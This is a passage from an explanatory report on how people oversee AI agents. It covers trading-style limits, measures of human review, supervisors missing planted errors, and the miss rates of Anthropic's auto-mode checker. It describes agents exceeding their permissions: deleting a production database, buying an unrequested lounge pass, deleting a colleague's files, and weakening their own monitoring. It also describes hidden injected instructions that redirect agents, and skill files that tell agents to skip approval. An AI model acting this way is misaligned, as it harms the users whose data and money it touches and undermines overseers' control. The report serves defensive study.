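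InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a similar difficulty on 24 August 2015. Safeguards delayed the opening of many stocks, so traders in funds that held those stocks had no current prices for them. Fund prices plunged and triggered most of the day's 1,278 trading halts. The delays cannot fully explain the turmoil, because a fund of Nasdaq stocks also swung violently even though all of its stocks opened on time. One critic in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought the five-minute halts were too short, because some securities resumed trading and then halted again.

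A pre-trade limit acts earlier: the broker's system checks each order before sending it and rejects any that looks wrong in price or size, seems to duplicate another, or would take the firm past a set amount of capital. The SEC had required such checks since 2011. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. If the two had been connected, the router might have stopped near $2 million instead of building positions of about $6.65 billion.

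A kill switch disconnects a system entirely, either when a person presses it or when losses pass a set level. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic version for some of its strategies, but the faulty router had none. A kill switch stops further actions but does not undo earlier ones. When the orders stopped, Knight still owned billions of dollars of stock it had not meant to buy, and its loss came from those positions.

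### What carries over to general-purpose agents

Pre-trade limits carry over best. Besides capping each refund, the retailer's payment tool can reject repeated claims and any payment that would take the day's total past a ceiling, much as a broker's system does. Hourly limits on emails sent or records deleted work the same way. Each caps the number of acts directly, so the damage no longer depends on how quickly somebody notices.

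These limits work only when a number reveals the mistake. Trading programs mostly do one kind of thing, which price and quantity describe well. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sees the main change from earlier financial software to agents as firms automating a whole chain of gathering information, interpreting it and acting, rather than just narrow rules and predictions. A limit on payments would not catch a misleading email from such an agent. Gong expects financial firms to keep agents supervised and within tight bounds in the near term, which would keep such limits useful. That expectation is a conceptual judgement rather than a finding about what firms do.

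Market safeguards also depend on every order passing through a single point. An exchange can halt trading in a contract because all the trades go through its computers. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay on deletions, but the PocketOS agent sent its command by another route that had no delay. For a limit to work, the company has to place it where all routes meet, which in this case was the deletion itself. For agents that work across many companies' services, there may be no such point, as Reid and colleagues found when they considered who could order a halt.

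Stopping also has to be safer than continuing. It usually is for refunds, since customers can wait an hour for their money. This is less clear for an agent moving a database between servers, because an abrupt stop could leave both copies incomplete. Engineers can divide such tasks into steps that an operator can interrupt safely, but they have to do it beforehand. Markets also have an authority that can cancel trades afterwards. A retailer can ask for mistaken refunds back, but nobody is obliged to cancel them.

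Slowing every agent down would restore time for people to react, but it would also sacrifice the benefits of speed. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of stress. This favours controls that intervene only in exceptional cases.

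### Does a regulator have to be as fast as what it regulates?

In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot govern systems that move faster than oversight. The argument draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Norbert Wiener showed that control by feedback depends on timely observation, and Rohde reads Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety as requiring a regulator to have at least as much complexity and speed as the system it regulates. Legislatures, courts and auditors are far slower than agents, so Rohde concludes that oversight must run continuously while the agents work. The paper is conceptual and presents no data of its own.

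A heated room illustrates Wiener's point. If the heater warms the room by one degree a minute and the thermostat reads the temperature five minutes late, the room overshoots the set temperature by five degrees. The formula for acts before a stop works the same way, but multiplies the payment rate by the delay.

Ashby's law, however, is about variety rather than speed. Suppose a regulator faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, and no single response turns two disturbances into the same outcome. Then at least D/R different outcomes remain. A refund desk with three responses to twelve kinds of false claim will have at least four outcomes, no matter how quickly it works.

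The flash crash is evidence against the claim about speed. Regulators needed months to work out what had happened, but the E-mini's fall was stopped by a rule that the exchange had written in advance and built into its trade-matching software. An institution can therefore take its time choosing a threshold, as long as the control that applies it to trades is fast. Even the control can be slow if the action can wait, as Railway's 48-hour delay shows. Speed is also not sufficient, since the trading firms' automatic pauses reacted at once and made the market for individual stocks worse.

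The part of the argument about variety is harder to answer. A threshold helps only if someone has thought of the right thing to measure, and PocketOS did not anticipate that a token for web domains could delete its data. The more an agent can do, the more such possibilities people have to anticipate. Restricting the agent's actions reduces the number of disturbances instead of adding responses, so Ashby's law supports the principle of least privilege. But restriction is of little help to a company that bought an agent because it can do almost anything.

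### How quickly institutions learn

Institutions also have to change their rules as they learn, and their record is mixed. The SEC approved the first trading pauses for individual stocks within five weeks of the flash crash. The fuller inquiry took longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the two agencies' staff findings to 30 September 2010 and an advisory committee's recommendations to 18 February 2011, more than nine months after the crash.

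Knight had more than a year to comply with the rule before its failure. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders. Railway also knew about the gap in its protection, since an employee had explained it to the forum customer in April, and it closed the gap within days of Crane's post. Both companies delayed more because of their priorities than because they couldn't keep up.

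Agents do seem to have made Railway's old design more dangerous, though. Abdelwahab explains that the company built its service for engineers, whose scripts relied on commands taking effect immediately, and that many customers now use it through agents. The design that suited engineers left these customers exposed. This is the best evidence in these cases that rules are failing to keep up with change, and it comes from a company explaining its own failure.

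Lawmakers have tried to learn about incidents sooner by requiring developers to report them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers of frontier models 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. The Paypers gives both deadlines in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The last column of the table below shows how many actions an agent would complete in each period at two actions a second.

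| Period | Length | Acts at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the PocketOS database | 9 seconds | 18 |
| Steepest fall of the E-mini | 4.5 minutes | 540 |
| Knight's faulty trading | 45 minutes | 5,400 |
| Railway's period for undoing a deletion | 48 hours | 345,600 |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 518,400 |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 2,592,000 |
| First pauses for individual stocks | 5 weeks | 6,048,000 |

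A report on either schedule comes far too late to stop an agent. If New York's deadline had applied to PocketOS from the moment of the deletion, the report could have arrived after Railway had restored the data. Reports do help with changing rules, which is slower. The SEC approved its first single-stock pauses in five weeks. New York's 72 hours is less than a tenth of that time, and California's 15 days is more than two fifths. However, both laws place the duty on large model developers, so a company that only uses an agent, as PocketOS did, has no deadline under either.

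## How much human review is left at the checkpoints?

Fixed limits can't detect some mistakes, such as a misleading email, so someone has to read what the agent produces. How often people review an agent's work is easier to measure than how well they review it. Most of the measurements come from programming, where agents are already common.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The rest come from its API, which other firms use to run agents on Anthropic's models. There the company sees separate tool calls, such as a single database query, and can't reliably tell which belong to the same session. Privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting the underlying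 data, so Claude classified it.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. These figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users were probably never typical, and part of the difference may reflect who keeps using the tool rather than a change in users' habits.

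Anthropic also timed each turn, the stretch from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. In the autumn, one turn in a thousand lasted nearly 25 minutes or longer, and by early January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because its user base doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

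Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A clerk supervising the refund agent could likewise approve fewer actions and interrupt more. While the agent has to ask before each payment, the clerk can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once the clerk lets the agent pay on its own, interrupting is the only way to stop a bad payment. Anthropic interprets its figures in this way, as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

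That is plausible, but the two rates can't show whether people step in more or less often overall, because neither includes refusals at the approval prompt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and longer turns leave more time for interruptions. Not every interruption is a correction. Users interrupted to supply technical context or correct something in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%.

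Interrupting an agent also protects less than approving its actions beforehand because, like a kill switch, it stops only payments that haven't been made yet. This is acceptable in most programming, since a developer can undo a change to a file. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of API tool calls as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in its sample of nearly a million.

The API figures are more worrying for complex work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The overall figure was 73%. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a firm may review the agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see.

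### Later measurements

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions by other researchers, found a similar but slightly lower rate of interruption, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. It also counted corrections, which Anthropic's rates leave out. Users wrote back to correct what the agent had just done after about 46% of prompts, and corrections and interruptions together covered 50.2% of prompts. The share was much the same in "vibe coding", where people leave all the code-writing to the agent. This is good evidence that users don't simply accept whatever they get, though most of these corrections came after the agent had finished.

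The two studies differ on how often agents stop on their own. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, user interruptions were more common. An agent's questions can bring a person back at a useful moment, but only if the agent detects that it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

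Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies that connect their systems to Jellyfish, which tracks software teams' output. The median session lasted one minute, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes. Agents spent some of that time waiting, and one ran for more than three hours because automated tests had not finished. Turns became much longer for a while when users adopted a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The longest passed 150 minutes but had settled near 90 by late April, within the previous model's range.

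Jellyfish Research defines a turn as a stretch of agent activity that ends when the person next does something. It found that people were involved for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of ordinary ones. A turn can become very long only if the person leaves the agent alone, so the definition itself produces much of this difference. The records also don't show whether someone was reading the screen without acting.

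These studies also cover only one product, and software suits light supervision because developers can run the code to see whether it works. A lawyer checking a contract, or a clerk judging whether a photograph shows a broken kettle, has no such test. Anthropic expects people to hand over control more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### The arithmetic of review

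Suppose the retailer's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a clerk needs two minutes to review each one:

1,000 actions × 2 minutes = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours of review a day

That is more than four people's working time, even without breaks. A single clerk with eight hours could review 240 of the actions at two minutes each, or all of them at 29 seconds each. Whether full review is worth paying for depends on how long the work would have taken a person. If each action saves ten minutes of human work, a two-minute review uses up a fifth of the time saved. If judging a claim takes as long as handling it, full review uses up all the time saved.

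For this reason, IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. People can still review some actions. If only 5% of the retailer's actions are payments above $200, a clerk can review all of them in an hour and forty minutes a day.

For the rest, the retailer can do what auditors have long done and check a random sample. If a share p of the actions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one mistake is:

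1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The agent takes 30,000 actions in a month. If one in 200 is wrong, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. Reviewing the sample takes 20 hours, compared with 1,000 for the whole log. But the log contains 150 mistakes, and the sample will include only about three of them. Sampling can therefore show the retailer that the agent has a fault, but it does little for the roughly 147 other customers affected unless the retailer then looks for them.

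### Why checkpoints thin out

People remove checkpoints mainly to save time, but not always in one deliberate step. IMDA describes how approvals work in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The agent can read files without approval. It needs permission to edit them, but one approval lasts for the whole session. Permission to run a command can become permanent for that project. The number of requests therefore falls as the developer works, without anyone choosing full automatic approval. CodeBuddy can still require a new approval when a familiar-looking command appears riskier than before.

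Instructions written by someone else can also remove checkpoints. Developers give coding agents "skills", which are files of reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines how these instructions loosen or tighten human oversight. A developer who installs a skill for its useful parts may also install a line telling the agent to proceed without asking.

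Many users want fewer approval requests. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. The sample is small, but it is believable that people want better review and also less of it, because supervising is tiring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers considered supervising agents demanding even when their workload had decreased. Managers who count only the agent's output will see review as a delay. The paper recommends that managers count supervision as work and leave time for it.

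### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of code changes they completed each month, with the help of AI. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes, known as pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. At most software companies, a colleague reads a pull request before it joins the shared code, so this review is a natural checkpoint.

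The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of roughly 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI. They can't say how much of the remaining increase came from AI, because it reached everyone at once. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

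The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

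| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, so reviewers' workload alone is a poor measure of oversight. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the silent approvals are weaker evidence of lost oversight than the 99 changes that nobody read.

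Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive human review as comparable ones without the label, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. The decline in human review was therefore not simply a matter of reviewers trusting AI too much. The company had kept the checkpoint but rebuilt it around automated rather than human review, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

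The strongest evidence against alarm is that the share of changes developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they claim no more than that, because reverts miss many defects and outages as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and security flaws can go unnoticed for years. In *SWE-chat*, vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. They also fixed more vulnerabilities, 0.08 per thousand lines compared with 0.04, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

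The company had a public target, many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on their reviewers. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Neither step requires a new kind of institution. The German agencies in Schmitz and colleagues' interviews mostly review at milestones, so they would find it harder to apply this advice to a constant stream of decisions.

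### Security flaws waiting for repair

At that company, much of the extra work bypassed human reviewers. Extra work can also create a backlog for them, as it has in Project Glasswing. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used the project to give security researchers and companies access to its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step", and its public dashboard shows the numbers falling at each stage that requires human work. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers and knew of 629 that they had patched.

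Critics count fewer repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, 217 counts flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers released a patch, whether or not they replied. The higher figure measures repairs better, but it is still only about 12% of the flaws reported.

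The gap between findings and fixes is also growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger on 8 September and 2 November. In those eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, more than 200 a day, and marked 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in a harsh verdict. Patches also normally lag behind reports, but repairs could not plausibly catch up while findings arrive at that rate.

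Some of the checking has moved to maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to them without review by an outside firm, in some cases because they had asked for this. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and had analysed 34. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, a change that KIberblick attributes to the volume of reports from all sources.

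Large companies repairing their own products have coped better. Anthropic reported earlier in the project that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are selected successes, but they suggest that the backlog depends partly on who pays for the people and tools to clear it, since an open-source maintainer can receive a thousand free bug reports without any extra staff to read them.

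Senders can also submit fewer reports. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and checks each finding before reporting it, which limits how many it can send. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says 80% of them are now fixed.

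## Does the review that remains catch mistakes?

A clerk can open every claim that the refund agent passes on and still approve the fraudulent ones. Researchers were testing how well people check automated systems decades before language-model agents existed, and most results were discouraging.

### What research showed before agents

Automation bias leads people, including experts, to make two kinds of mistake. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes them in a review of the experiments. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a clerk might overlook a forged photograph because the refund agent didn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the system's advice despite contrary evidence, as when a clerk refunds a broken kettle on the agent's advice although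 the courier's record shows that no kettle ever arrived.

People also reject good advice. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Police in London instead trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But people do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that scored families' risk.

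Green compared this research with 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed American risk-scoring tools. Twenty of the 41 restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them, and that the promise of oversight makes governments comfortable with algorithms they should have fixed or rejected.

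The documents are not a random sample, but the argument rests mainly on the experiments, most of which concern a single prediction or piece of advice. An agent, however, may ask for permission in the middle of a long task, so its reviewer also has to know what the earlier steps did.

### Why a more reliable agent can have a worse reviewer

Suppose a clerk reviews an agent's decisions on 240 claims a day. If the agent is wrong about one claim in ten, the clerk meets 24 mistakes a day, so careful checking regularly finds something. If the error rate falls to one in 2,400, the clerk meets one mistake every ten working days. Nearly every check then finds nothing, so reading less carefully seems to make no difference, and the clerk gets little practice at recognising mistakes. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

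A worse reviewer does not necessarily mean more harm:

mistakes let through = claims × share wrong × share of mistakes the reviewer misses

In 2,400 claims, the careless agent makes 240 mistakes, and an alert clerk who catches 80% of them lets 48 through. The reliable agent makes an average of one mistake in the same number of claims, and a bored clerk who catches 10% of mistakes lets through an average of 0.9. Customers are far better off with the reliable agent. But the clerk now stops only one mistake in every 24,000 claims on average, so the retailer can't count on the clerk to prevent a rare and ruinous one.

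There is little direct evidence of this effect with agents, because experimenters have mostly kept the agent's error rate fixed. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment in which paid testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Either growing trust or tiredness could explain the drop.

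### What people catch when they supervise agents

Only a few experiments have measured how many planted errors supervisors catch in agents' work. In two of them, the participants' only task was supervising.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers twelve requests each to approve or refuse. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report, and it then asks permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

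| What the display showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

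Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether rearranging them helped is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points in the approval rate for bad requests to a rise of about 4. Better review also took twice as long as the ordinary prompt and blocked a few more good requests. Even with the best display, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests, in a test where half the requests were bad.

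Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. For another group, a model screened the actions first and referred ten of them to the person. These included all seven excessive actions, yet people in this group blocked only 53.9% of them.

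Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group, so the comparison with the others is not fully randomised. Some approvals may also have been reasonable choices rather than oversights. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome.

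People notice much less when they have other work to do. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 online participants used agents for jobs such as choosing between candidates or answering email. The researchers had tampered with the agents, for instance by hiding an instruction in a CV that changed the ranking. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those warned once at the start said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% with a constant reminder on screen and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. Technical experts did slightly worse than other users. These figures measure suspicion rather than refusal. The paper also gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes, so only the broad pattern is safe to use.

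The alerts helped most where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% with a badly written cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% with an email agent that leaked information and deleted the evidence.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half the answers were wrong. The old display showed the agent's steps and screenshots at length, while the new one listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. The published averages imply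 that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. They found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its 22 participants completed eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each website contained a manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. People and the agent together avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 tasks, equally often on four, and less often on two. Operator was the best of six agents at avoiding such designs, so the agent itself explains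 some of this result. Participants also noticed manipulations less often while supervising (34% of the time) than while working alone (41%). They often avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, which works as long as stopping it causes little disruption.

### Letting a model approve

A company can also hand approval to another model. In Claude Code this is called auto mode, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

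Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files, and edit them within the project, without a check. A separate model compares other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, with what the user asked for. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. When it blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the user. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, and the default rules also cover commands that disable logging or change the agent's permissions.

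In its own first tests, Anthropic found that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The 52 cases are the most realistic, but with so few, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The August publication compares the checker with people. Through a research vendor it does not name, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The remaining 11% would still have passed. The published counts give the full breakdown:

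| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

More of the same human review would have added very little. If a tester had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only six of the 116 commands it wrongly allowed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, testers would have stopped about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

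The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. The experiment also compares the checker with people clicking through routine prompts, rather than with people carefully reviewing one important decision. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also ran or arranged the other tests. It worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on artificial attacks, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after changes to the checker. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks through hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without the checker, so most of the protection came from the models. In a sample of real sessions that its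 safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users choose their own mode, and those who approve manually may be doing different work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation. Willison doubts that any checker could stop an attack in which one software package tells the agent to run a second, harmless-sounding package that steals data. Willison thinks it is safer to run agents without access to anything they could damage or leak.

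In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, university researchers Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested the checkers on harder cases. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services. When an agent went beyond what the user was entitled to change, Claude Code's checker approved the action in 13 of 24 cases (54%), Codex's in 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's in 28 of 35 (80%). These figures can't be used to rank the products because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

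These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment because the two studies tested different kinds of error. Anthropic's planted commands looked dangerous in themselves. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old files without mentioning who owns them, and the agent deletes a colleague's files as well as the user's. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checker had no access to it. Anthropic had noticed a related weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses its staff examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

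### Designing better checkpoints

Stating a task's limits in advance is an old remedy applied earlier in the process, and it has the best evidence behind it. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Using a stronger model as the checker had not consistently helped. Once the agents had the rules too, none proposed an action outside its limits in 384 new runs. The researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so the results apply to cases where somebody has already thought of the right rule.

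Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script did. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approving model that receives a report of a command's effects from a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. In one test, the user asked for a database update, and the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but the new approver blocked it after the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. A typical approval took about three seconds. The method works only for effects that a sandbox can reproduce, such as changes to files and databases.

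A more common proposal is to ask for approval only when an act is high-stakes or irreversible. IMDA recommends this, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds acts that are ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary work. Some indirect evidence supports it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. People may think harder about a whole plan, though plans may also need changing more often. In Yan's experiment, screening cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people still approved nearly half of the excessive actions. The system must also recognise which acts are high-stakes, and sending a report to an approved auditor would probably not have counted as one.

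People can also oversee agents at stages other than approval. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Besides approving actions, the developers set controls beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results.

An organisation can monitor its reviewers by tracking how often they override the agent and how long they take, but neither figure means much alone. A clerk who rejects 3% of claims may have found every bad one or may have clicked at random. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the quickest decisions were the worst, but the display with the fewest bad approvals was also faster to use than the log. A clerk who approves a complicated claim in two seconds has probably not read it, but one who takes a minute may still have misunderstood it. None of these experiments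 tested whether tracking such figures improves review.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Anthropic did this safely in its experiment by showing testers the text of a dangerous command that would not run even if they approved it. The retailer could similarly add one false claim a day to each clerk's queue and block its payment. After 20 working days, a clerk who had caught ten of the 20 false claims would have a measured rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The retailer would learn more by pooling the results of several clerks. Clerks would also see mistakes more often, which might help keep them alert.

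It is still unclear whether such tests improve later review. More than 90% of Li and colleagues' participants who noticed the deception after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more careful in future, but nobody checked whether they were. Green would require a government agency to publish evidence that its reviewers can oversee an algorithm effectively, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm in important decisions.

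## When several agents work together, can a failure be traced to the one that caused it?

When a mistake gets past the reviewers, the retailer needs to find its source to repair the right agent. With one agent, it can mostly do this by keeping a log. When several agents pass work to one another, one may make an error that a second repeats and a third turns into a payment. Researchers call finding the source "failure attribution". People can do it by reading the transcript, but this is slow, so since 2025 researchers have been testing how well language models can do it.

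### The decisive error

Suppose the retailer splits its refund work among three agents. A photo agent judges the damage, a policy agent checks that the customer claimed within 30 days, and a payment agent pays or refuses. A customer sends a picture of an undamaged kettle:

1. The photo agent opens the claim and the picture.
2. The photo agent reports that the kettle is cracked.
3. The policy agent finds that the kettle arrived nine days ago and approves the refund.
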